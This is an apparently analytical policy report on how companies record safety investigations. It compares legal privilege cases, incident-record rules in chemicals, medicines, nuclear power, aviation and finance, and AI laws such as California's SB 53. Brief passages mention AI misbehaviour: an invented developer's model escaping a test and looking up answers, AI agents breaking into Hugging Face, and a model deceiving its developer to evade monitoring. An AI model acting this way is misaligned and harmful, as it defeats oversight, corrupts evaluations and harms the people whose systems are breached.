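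Barko's lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2014), asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. They argued that courts had previously looked for the primary purpose of an investigation, and that the looser test would protect documents that weren't really legal. KBR's employees had signed a confidentiality agreement that mentioned possible harm to the company's reputation but not legal advice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

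According to Courthouse News, the appeals court worried, reasonably, that the trial judge's approach would strip privilege from the internal investigations of every business legally required to run a compliance programme. Those businesses would then tell their lawyers less. But the decision means that a legal duty to investigate doesn't give outsiders a right to read the results. If a law required Calder only to investigate its server, Calder could have its lawyers run the investigation and claim privilege over the findings.

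### How sharing a report can waive protection

A company can lose, or "waive", these protections by sharing what they cover. Telling an outsider the substance of a confidential communication is usually enough to waive privilege. Work-product protection is harder to waive, because the company generally has to give the material to an adversary or make it much easier for an adversary to get.

Regulators reward companies under investigation for co-operating, and they want to know what witnesses said. Some lawyers tried to satisfy them by describing the interviews aloud while withholding the written notes. *SEC v. Herrera* (2017) showed that this may not keep the notes protected from disclosure.

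The law firm Morgan Lewis investigated accounting problems at General Cable, a manufacturer. In October 2013 its lawyers met SEC staff and gave "oral downloads" of 12 witness interviews, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*. The SEC credited this co-operation when it announced a $6.5 million penalty against the company. It then charged two executives of a subsidiary with fraud, and they demanded the law firm's records of those interviews.

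In *SEC v. Herrera*, Magistrate Judge Jonathan Goodman ordered a law firm to hand over interview notes after it had told the SEC what they said. He was "not convinced" that there was "a meaningful distinction" between giving the SEC an interview note and telling it the same things, as Paul, Weiss' *Recent Decision Finds Waiver Based on Oral Downloads to the SEC* reported. He treated the SEC as an adversary even though the company was helping it. The order also covered the lawyers' underlying notes, according to the New York Law Journal's *Preserving Privilege in Government Investigations in Light of SEC v. Herrera* (2018).

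The waiver covered only the interviews that Morgan Lewis had described. The firm had also shared interview records with General Cable's auditor, Deloitte, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Oral Downloads of Counsel Interviews Waived Attorney Work Product Protection from Disclosure* explains that Goodman treated an auditor as having a common interest with the company. Lawyers who give a regulator only general impressions may keep their protection. The decision doesn't bind other courts. But regulators had routinely told lawyers that oral accounts were safe because they conveyed only facts, and NYU's *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* calls *Herrera* the clearest rejection of that argument.

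*Herrera* was fair to the two executives, who were defending themselves against charges that rested partly on an account they hadn't heard. But because describing an interview to a regulator can expose the notes of it, the ruling gives lawyers an unfortunate incentive to tell the regulator less or take fewer notes.

Saying little in public is also legally safer. In a 2025 case against Meta, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* distinguished public statements of "general conclusions", which don't waive privilege, from statements that disclose a protected communication. A company can therefore announce that an investigation cleared its chief executive and keep the lawyers' advice private, but each further detail it discloses makes the advice harder to keep private. This could help explain why OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale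 review gave so little detail, though a wish to avoid embarrassment would explain it equally well.

### What happened to reports on cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the best comparison for AI incidents. In both fields, a company has to work out quickly how something got in or out of its systems. Its engineers need the answer to fix the problem, and anyone harmed may want it for a lawsuit.

In 2019 Capital One, a US bank, discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a company that investigates cyberattacks. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, and Capital One then shared it with its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor.

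Capital One customers sued over a data breach and asked for Mandiant's report on it. In May 2020, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a more senior judge upheld the order the following month. The main question was whether Capital One would have obtained a very similar report even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit, and the magistrate judge concluded that it would have. A bank needs to know how a hacker got in whether or not anyone sues. Capital One had also first paid Mandiant from a budget for business needs, not legal ones, and adding a law firm to the contract didn't change the report's purpose.

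Hiring a consultant only after a breach doesn't guarantee protection either. When hackers attacked the law firm Clark Hill, its outside lawyers hired a consultant under an agreement made after the breach. In January 2021, a federal court in Washington still ordered Clark Hill to produce the consultant's report. Alston & Bird (2021) noted that Clark Hill seemed to have learned about the incident only from this consultant, whom it had hired for cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice. The court was bound by the generous test in *Kellogg Brown & Root*, so even under that test, putting lawyers in charge isn't always enough. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) described an emerging trend of such decisions.

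Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling* sets out a serious reply from lawyers. A company that has suffered a breach needs legal advice, and its lawyers can't give good advice unless an expert explains what happened. But the engineers usually need the same explanation, so, perversely, the more useful a report is for fixing the problem, the weaker its claim to protection from disclosure. Including recommendations, or sending the report to the people who could carry them out, makes it look like a business document.

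For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, and closely restrict which of the client's employees can learn the conclusions. Some lawyers ask for no written report at all, which leaves no report for a plaintiff to obtain if the claim of privilege fails.

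The pressure also affects assessments that companies commission before an attack. Lawyers told the researchers that they "explicitly tried to prevent risk assessment reports that showed significant or glaring vulnerabilities", according to a passage quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Among other things, they objected to red labels on the worst problems, which an engineer would probably find the most helpful part of the report.

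Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Schwarcz and colleagues also did not measure whether companies with fewer written reports suffered more attacks afterwards. Forensic investigators might exaggerate the harm that lawyers do, since the two groups compete for influence over the response to an attack. Lawyers' own admissions of this harm are more convincing because they reflect badly on the lawyers.

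AI companies may behave differently. Their own engineers do much of the investigating, and would probably leave behind messages and test results whatever the lawyers preferred. OpenAI also let two outside groups publish 91 pages on the Hugging Face incident, so fear of lawsuits doesn't always prevent publication. But an AI company that wants a frank technical report faces the same choice as Capital One, and the same uncertainty about who will eventually read it.

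### Employees who avoid leaving a trace

Fear of legal discovery can lead staff to avoid writing things down even when no lawyer has told them to. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had avoided a channel on the messaging service Slack because they feared their words would end up in court. The channel was for discussing a possible investment of about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had a large stake.

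The subject was a business deal, not safety. Some staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarised the Journal's report. Altman took no part in the formal decision, and OpenAI decided not to invest. But the employees who stayed out of the channel may have had the doubts most worth recording, because the proposal would have greatly increased the value of their chief executive's shares.

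Their fear was realistic. In January 2026, Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, published extracts from the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. Musk had obtained them through discovery. OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that his selection was misleading. An employee who saw this could easily conclude that writing a candid message about Altman's investments was a bad idea. Avoiding the channel didn't keep the affair private, however. In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted the report about it when it wrote to Altman to demand documents on conflicts of interest.

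This is one press report about an unknown number of employees, and it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI has kept a safety concern out of writing. The same motive could easily apply to safety concerns, though, because a message that a model is unsafe would interest a plaintiff at least as much as a message that a fusion reactor won't work.

### When lawyers tell researchers what to write

Lawyers routinely advise companies to write carefully. Courts hearing lawsuits over Meta's effect on teenagers have disagreed about when careful writing becomes concealment.

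The dispute concerns four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits. In two, Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to remove parts of their research about how vulnerable teenage users were, because government investigators might use it. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned changes to a presentation for executives about harmful content.

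Meta handed the documents over in a lawsuit brought by the District of Columbia, then demanded them back as privileged. The District relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses privilege if it uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. Courts in the District also apply the exception to some other serious misconduct. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled for the District, noting that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability.

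Probable cause is a low standard, and the judge expressly did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reported that Meta called the conversations routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) reported that the judge refused to reconsider in January 2026, rejecting what she called Meta's "sleight of hand" in describing the documents.

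Later that month, two courts in California considered the same four documents and reached the opposite result. In *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, Berman (2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. The court agreed that privilege would not protect advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But Meta confirmed that it still had the earlier versions of the research documents and slides, so they could be compared with the later ones. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and let it keep the lawyers' advice private. If those versions turned out not to exist, the states and families suing Meta could seek the advice again.

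Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to overturn Judge Williams's orders. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supported Meta. They argued in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that almost any advice about reducing legal risk could be said to obscure liability, so companies would no longer know which conversations with their lawyers would stay confidential. The appeals court refused Meta's request on 16 July 2026. It would have stepped in only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding against Meta, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The orders therefore stand, but the appeals court did not decide that they were right.

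The California state court held that advice about the direction of future research stays privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. The California approach seems better on the narrow question of evidence, because it protects the record without exposing every cautious conversation about wording. But it depends on software that keeps old versions, and it doesn't help when no first version was written. The Chamber and NetChoice also cite, as an example of ordinary advice, a legal manual that suggests lawyers tell staff to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". A lawyer who tells Calder's engineers to delete a finding risks losing privilege, but one who tells them to report it by phone before anyone writes it down probably doesn't.

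### Do the better reasons justify having no record?

Another reason to avoid writing, besides fear of lawsuits, is that some AI safety findings are dangerous in themselves. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a full report might include the instructions. But the people who must fix the model need those details, and an oral briefing would leave them relying on memory. The company can put the dangerous material in a separate file that very few people can open, perhaps on a computer with no network connection, since AI agents have broken into company systems. The main report can then record who decided what, how serious the finding was, and what the model did, without explaining how to repeat it.

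Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to keep findings out of writing. AI companies already store their models and training methods digitally, and these are worth far more to a competitor than most incident reports. If a lawsuit requires a company to produce sensitive material, a judge can limit who sees it. Protecting trade secrets justifies removing some passages before publication, but it hardly ever justifies not writing them down.

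Fairness to the people under investigation deserves more weight. An early suspicion can be wrong, and a written accusation may hurt someone's reputation for years. Restricted documents also leak, as the memos accusing Altman did. But an oral accusation can end a career too, and the accused can't easily correct a statement that exists only in the directors' memories. It would be fairer to write the allegation down, attach the person's reply and limit who can read both. The company could leave names out of any version for engineers, who mainly need to know why an alert was missed.

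Candour is the hardest reason to rebut. People may tell an investigator more if they trust that their words will stay confidential, and the Supreme Court relied on this in *Upjohn* when it said that investigations would otherwise be less thorough. A company can partly protect a frightened witness by recording the findings without attributing remarks, but it can't promise that a court will never order it to hand over the document. Limiting access inside the company doesn't prevent such an order, so a restricted record is an adequate substitute for an oral briefing only if the law reliably upholds the restriction.

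Schwarcz and colleagues propose making the materials from cyberattack investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Investigators could then write recommendations without weakening their client's position in court, and companies would have less reason to route every finding through a law firm.

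## What must other industries write down after a safety problem?

A US chemical plant that narrowly avoids an explosion must write down what it found, as must a drug factory with a failed batch or a nuclear plant that loses a safety system. The rules differ in which events they cover, what the company must write and who can read it. An AI company that works out why its model escaped a test can often decide whether to write down its findings.

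### Chemicals: a report after every near miss

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires employers at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic chemical release in the workplace, and any near miss that could reasonably have caused one. The rule is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, available in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

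The investigation must start within 48 hours. The team must include at least one person who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work played a part. When the team finishes, the employer must write a report giving the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, a description of what happened, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The employer must keep the report for five years. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Incident investigation*, requires the same contents and retention period.

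The rule sets no deadline for finishing the report, and nobody has to sign it. But the employer must have a system for dealing promptly with each finding and recommendation, and must document what it did about them. It must also go through the report with everyone whose work the findings affect. Employees and their representatives have a right to see the report and all other information that the rule requires the employer to develop.

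Workers' right to read OSHA-required reports matters because a court in *Kellogg Brown & Root* let a company claim privilege over an investigation that regulations had required. An employer would struggle to claim privilege over an OSHA report, because OSHA sets its contents and workers can read it. The employer could still ask its lawyers to commission a separate, franker analysis and try to keep it private.

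A near miss can also stay on the record for much longer than five years. The employer must update the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years, and the analysis must identify earlier incidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The employer must keep these analyses for as long as the process exists.

OSHA doesn't automatically receive the incident report. Under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, an employer must tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. OSHA will probably learn of a near miss only if it inspects the plant or a worker complains.

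### Medicines: any unexplained discrepancy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturing in the United States. Under eCFR's *Production record review*, a drug maker's quality control unit must review and approve the production records of each batch before the company releases it. If there is an unexplained discrepancy, or if the batch or an ingredient fails its specification, the company must investigate thoroughly, even if it has already shipped the batch. It must also check any other batches and products that the same problem might have affected. The company must write a record of the investigation that includes the conclusions and the follow-up.

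A discrepancy can be as small as a yield slightly outside the expected range. FDA's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports* says that an unusual amount of waste may also need an explanation. The tablets may be fine, but the company can't be sure until somebody finds out what went wrong.

The FDA's trigger would catch more AI incidents than OSHA's. At Calder, the invented AI developer, the safety lead saw an unexpected network request, typed "configuration error" and closed the ticket. Under a rule like OSHA's, the lead could argue that no investigation was required because the request couldn't reasonably have led to a catastrophe. A rule like the FDA's would require a thorough investigation because the request was an unexplained discrepancy, and the lead's guess would not meet that requirement.

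AI models produce odd results all the time, so a developer that had to investigate every one would probably write a lot of bad reports. Drug makers can cope with such a requirement because each product has a written specification and most batches meet it.

Drug makers must generally keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, according to eCFR's *General requirements*. FDA inspectors can read and copy them. At least once a year, companies must also review their investigations of each drug to decide whether to change its specification or how they make it. The same regulation requires companies to notify the responsible executives in writing about investigations of complaints and returned drugs, but it doesn't mention investigations of production discrepancies.

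The FDA's rule has no deadline for finishing an investigation either. But the company can't release the batch until its quality control unit approves the records, so a slow investigation costs it money. This financial pressure may well work better than a deadline.

### The same near miss under both rules

Suppose an invented drug company, Marlow, coats tablets on a production line that contains 12,000 pounds of acetone, a flammable solvent, not counting storage tanks. OSHA's rule covers flammable liquids in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more. At 2 a.m. on Monday 1 June, a ventilation fan fails and acetone vapour builds up to a dangerous level. An operator notices and stops the line before anything ignites. Later tests find too much acetone in the tablets.

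Under OSHA's rule, Marlow must investigate because an explosion could have killed its workers, and it must start by 2 a.m. on Wednesday. Under the FDA's rule, it must investigate because the batch failed its specification. If Marlow has finished both investigations a month later, the chemicals rule requires these documents:

- an incident report with the two dates, a description, the contributing factors and any recommendations;
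- a record of how Marlow has resolved the findings and recommendations, including any repairs;
- updated equipment information and operating procedures, if Marlow has made a change that affects them, such as fitting a different type of fan.

The medicines rules require these:

- the production record for the batch, which must include any investigation, as the 2019 edition of the regulations in govinfo's *Production record review* (2019) shows;
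- the results of the tests that the tablets failed;
- a written record of the investigation, with its conclusions and follow-up, covering any other batches that the faulty fan might have affected.

If an investigation is still open on 1 July, Marlow doesn't need the final report yet. It must make the ventilation safe before it uses the line again, but OSHA's rule doesn't require it to finish the report first. Under the FDA's rule, Marlow can't sell the batch while the investigation is open.

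The incident report covers how the vapour built up and how to prevent an explosion, while the batch record covers whether the tablets are fit to sell. A sensible company would connect the two records, since the same fan caused both problems, but neither rule requires it to.

Marlow's workers can read the incident report, and FDA inspectors can copy the batch investigation, but patients who take Marlow's tablets have no right to see either. Marlow doesn't have to notify OSHA, because nobody died or went to hospital. It doesn't have to notify the FDA either, because the batch never left the factory. If the tablets had already reached pharmacies, Marlow would generally have had three working days to alert the FDA.

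The documents might also leave out an important decision. Suppose an engineer asked for a new fan in April and a manager postponed the purchase. A good incident report would list the delay as a contributing factor. But neither rule required the manager to write down a reason in April, and by June the manager might remember the conversation differently.

### Nuclear power: reports that the public can read

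The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires US nuclear plants to keep internal records of safety problems and to send it reports on the more serious ones.

The internal duties come from Appendix B, a set of quality assurance requirements. Its Criterion XVI requires a plant's operator to find and correct problems promptly. For significant problems, the operator must also establish the cause, prevent a recurrence, document the problem, the cause and the correction, and report them to the appropriate managers. The NRC's rule for storing spent nuclear fuel, in FindLaw's *Corrective action*, has almost the same wording.

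Criterion XVII requires the operator to keep enough records to show how it carried out work that affects quality, including the results of inspections, tests and audits. Each inspection or test record must state who made it, what they found, whether the result was acceptable and what they did about any deficiency.

A duty to inform managers might have helped OpenAI's leaders in July 2026, when they didn't appreciate what one of their teams had seen in May. But under a rule like Criterion XVI, they would have received a written account only if someone had judged the May problem significant, and nobody understood its significance until July.

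Within 60 days of discovering a more serious event, the operator must send the NRC a written report explaining it. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* lists these events, which include a shutdown required by the plant's own technical limits, serious damage to a safety barrier, and anything that could have stopped a vital safety system from working. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* also requires operators to tell the NRC about emergencies and many other events soon after they happen.

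A nuclear plant operator's report must be clear to readers who understand nuclear plants but don't know that particular one. It must give dates and approximate times, the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and how the problem was discovered. It must also describe planned corrections and any similar events the operator knows of at the same plant, and name someone who can answer questions.

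The operator must also say which other systems could have done the job of the ones that failed. This helps readers judge how close the plant came to an accident. Calder's report could do the same by explaining what would have stopped the model if it had tried something more harmful than looking up answers.

The NRC normally puts event reports in its online library after removing any protected information, so a report that must be submitted usually becomes public. The regulation doesn't mention publication, and this practice depends on the NRC's policy on openness. Another regulator could receive equally detailed reports and publish none of them. For example, the report on the wiki incident that OpenAI sent to the European Commission is not public.

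The operator's full investigation of the cause usually stays at the plant, where NRC inspectors can read it, but the public can learn about some failures to investigate properly. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections of nuclear suppliers that led to findings under Criterion XVI, including one at Westinghouse in June 2024.

These rules may soon loosen. President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B. Applicants who meet certain conditions could adjust their quality assurance to how important each part of the plant is to safety, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Everyone else would stay under Appendix B. The NRC (2026) described the new option as more flexible and closer to international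 practice.

In September the NRC also proposed to update the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine record-keeping (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC's chairman said the changes would keep strong safety margins. The final version of the July proposal was due in February 2027, and the final version of the September proposal in March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulation completed under the president's order. The effect on public reporting will depend on which events operators no longer have to report.

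### Aviation: a system for managing risk

The Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to run a safety management system under Part 5 of its regulations. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators, some air-tour companies and some aircraft manufacturers, with deadlines running into 2027. These companies must look for hazards, assess the risks, choose ways to control them and check that the controls work.

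The company must assess risks when it introduces a new system or procedure, discovers a new hazard, or finds that a control isn't working. Part 5 therefore covers something like an AI company's safety reviews as well as its investigations. The company must also decide in advance which levels of management can accept a safety risk. At Calder, such a rule would have settled whether the chief executive could overrule the safety lead.

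The company must keep its safety monitoring results, including incident investigations, for at least five years, and the results of a risk assessment for as long as the control it led to remains relevant. Tying retention to the control is sensible. For example, if Calder cuts its test environment off from the internet, it should keep the reasons for as long as it uses that environment, so that a future engineer doesn't reconnect it to save time.

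But Part 5 doesn't require a standard investigation report or set a deadline for finishing one. "Results" could mean a full account of the evidence and arguments, or a spreadsheet with a risk score and the name of a control. The FAA can ask for information to check that the system meets the rules, but the company doesn't have to publish that information.

The public learns about air accidents mainly from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates them and publishes its own reports. People report many less serious events through confidential schemes that protect those who come forward. Manufacturers must also document their work on each aircraft in detail, though investigators never found a record of the removal of the door panel that blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024.

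### Medical devices: audits that inspectors could not read

Makers of medical devices must audit their own quality systems, and their senior managers must review how well those systems work. Until February 2026, FDA inspectors couldn't read the reports of these audits and reviews, or of manufacturers' audits of their suppliers, during a routine inspection. An inspector could ask an executive to certify in writing that the company had carried out and documented the audits and reviews, and when, and that it had made any necessary corrections.

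The FDA created the exemption to encourage candour. An auditor who knows that a regulator will read the report may describe a serious weakness in vague terms, or the company may choose an auditor who won't look very hard. But inspectors could still read complaint files and investigations of defective products, so a company couldn't keep its account of a particular failure private.

On 2 February 2026 the FDA switched to a regulation based on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The standard has no such exemption, and the FDA decided not to add one. It wanted its rules to match those of other countries, and noted that many manufacturers already showed these reports to foreign regulators and outside auditors.

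The FDA didn't conclude that candour was unimportant or that the exemption had failed to encourage it. The experience of manufacturers abroad suggests that companies can tolerate outsiders reading their audits, but it doesn't show that those audits are as frank as they would be if outsiders couldn't read them. Inspectors have had routine access for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether auditors in the United States have become more cautious.

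The old arrangement is still a useful model for AI companies. A regulator could insist on reading the investigation of a particular incident while leaving broader self-assessments private. If an OpenAI executive had been required to certify that the WilmerHale review was documented, outsiders could have learned whether a written report existed without seeing the findings.

### Finance: keeping messages and disagreements

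The SEC's Rule 17a-4 is the main rule on messages in US finance. It requires firms that trade securities to keep copies of all communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep them easy to reach for the first two. Firms must store electronic records so that nobody can alter or delete them without leaving a trace, and give the SEC copies promptly when it asks.

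Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep records but doesn't require anyone to create them. An employer has nothing to preserve if two traders discuss a deal in a corridor, but it must keep their texts if they discuss it on their own phones. Regulators have imposed large penalties on firms that failed to keep such texts. A similar rule wouldn't have made OpenAI's employees use the Slack channel about Helion, but it would have required the company to preserve their messages if they had moved the discussion to a private app.

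Auditors of listed companies must keep their working papers and related messages for seven years under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC rule that followed. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents about its work. Auditors must keep documents that contradict their final conclusions on a significant matter as well as those that support them. They must also keep records of how they resolved differences of professional judgement on such matters.

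The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the auditors of public companies, also requires them to create records of their work. An experienced auditor who had no part in the audit must be able to tell from the records what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The firm now has 14 days after releasing its audit report to assemble the final file, down from 45. After that it can add documents, with a date, a name and a reason, but it can't remove any.

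If the papers don't show that the team did necessary work, the firm must prove another way that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone isn't enough. This rule comes closer than any of the other industries' rules to forbidding a company to rely on an oral briefing.

### The rules compared

The table leaves out the internal quality assurance records of nuclear plants and device makers, and compares the remaining rules.

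| | Chemicals | Medicines | Nuclear event reports | Aviation | Securities firms' messages | Audit papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Catastrophic release or near miss | Unexplained discrepancy or failed specification | Event on a detailed list | New system or procedure, new hazard, failed control | Any business communication | Every audit |
| **Deadline** | Start within 48 hours; none for finishing | None, but the batch needs approval before release | 60 days from discovery | None for a report | Keep from the outset | Final file within 14 days of the audit report |
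| **Contents** | Events, contributing factors, recommendations | Conclusions and follow-up | Events, causes, safety consequences, corrections | Results of risk assessment and monitoring | Whatever people wrote | Work done, evidence, conclusions, disagreements |
| **Sign-off** | None stated | Quality control unit approves batch records | None stated; names a contact | Set levels of management accept risks | None for most messages | Papers show who reviewed the work |
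| **Retention** | Five years | Usually one year after the batch expires | Usually until the licence ends | Five years, or as long as a control is relevant | Three years | Seven years |
| **Who may inspect** | OSHA, employees and their representatives | FDA | NRC | FAA | SEC and the industry's own regulator | PCAOB and SEC |
| **What the public sees** | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely, though FDA warning letters describe some failures | The report, without protected information | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely | The audit report and summaries of PCAOB inspections |

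In chemicals, medicines and nuclear power, a company must investigate certain events, write down the causes or conclusions, and record what it did in response. Even a good recommendation is of little use if nobody checks whether the company followed it, and the record of the company's response makes that check possible.

Only the nuclear industry's incident reports routinely reach the public. In other industries, the law requires companies to keep records for a regulator and, in the chemical industry, for their own workers. Protecting trade secrets, being fair and encouraging candour are decent reasons not to publish these records. But patients and people who live near plants have to trust that an inspector will read them, and usually can't tell whether anyone has.

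The rules also require little documentation of decisions. After an accident at a chemical plant, the report must cover the factors that contributed to it, but the plant doesn't have to record every objection that a manager overruled beforehand. Auditors have the clearest duty to record disagreements, perhaps because an audit consists mostly of judgements. Audit papers are a better guide than factory records to how AI companies should document disagreements, because the decision to release a model is also largely a judgement, since tests rarely prove that a model is safe.

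### Where the comparison with AI is weak

These industries have had decades to agree on what counts as dangerous. OSHA's rule has a long list of chemicals, with the quantity of each that brings a plant under the rule. Drugs have specifications, and nuclear plants have written operating limits. An engineer can often tell that something has gone wrong by comparing a measurement with a set number.

AI companies have few such numbers, and no list settled whether the German wiki episode was reportable. A rule that relied on a list of known AI hazards would miss new ones, which in AI are often the most important. Other industries have this problem too. OSHA's near-miss rule requires judgement about what could reasonably have happened, and the FDA's rule covers discrepancies because nobody has explained them yet.

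A company also needs the NRC's permission to build and run a nuclear plant, and applicants must describe their quality assurance programme in their safety documents, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*. Bad records can therefore delay a project or put a licence at risk. Drug makers generally need approval before selling a new medicine. AI developers in the United States don't need a comparable federal licence to train or release a model, so a regulator who finds a missing report has less power over them.

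The NRC also stations inspectors at nuclear plants. They can walk around the plant, read about newly reported problems and ask why an operator classed one as minor. The agency still does this while cutting back elsewhere; its *News Releases* (2026) report that it adopted a "leaner" oversight process in March. No AI regulator has a comparable permanent presence at OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary and temporary.

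The chemicals rule is the best precedent on both points. A plant doesn't need a licence from OSHA to operate, and OSHA has far too few inspectors to station one at every site. The rule relies partly on employees, who can read the report and complain if it is wrong or missing. AI companies also employ many people who could spot a misleading account of an incident. But workers at a chemical plant have a legal right to see the report, while an AI company can usually decide which of its employees can see its reports.

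Finally, AI moves faster than the industries these rules were written for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out most of the attack within a week. A developer that took 60 days to report an incident might have released another model in the meantime, trained by the same methods and with the same fault. It might also have deleted the logs, as Calder's systems do after 30 days. But AI developers can often rerun a test with the same model to see whether it misbehaves again, which is much safer than restarting a faulty chemical process.

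## What do AI laws require companies to write, keep and publish?

Laws for frontier developers mostly require them to publish safety plans, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents to a government office. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and none of them requires a company to write up an internal safety investigation. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to explain in writing what caused a serious incident and why they decided to release a model.

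### California: plans, summaries and short incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

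California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

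So a large developer has to describe in writing how it makes decisions, but it doesn't have to write about any particular one. Calder, the invented developer, could publish an excellent description of its release process and still decide on a release in a forty-minute meeting without notes.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. The report doesn't have to name the person who approved the release or mention any objections to it.

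Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This provision doesn't itself require an assessment, but a company could hardly skip assessments altogether, because its framework must describe them and it must follow its framework. It still has a lot of freedom over how thorough they are.

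SB 53's duty to keep records is narrow. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe the redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. But because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave a finding out instead of redacting it, and the five-year rule then doesn't apply.

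The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

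The last kind doesn't require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the copy of the law on CounselStack, the reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to.

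California's deadline is much shorter than the 60 days US nuclear plants have to file a written report. But California doesn't require companies to cover causes or corrections in their reports, as the plants must, or to file a fuller report later.

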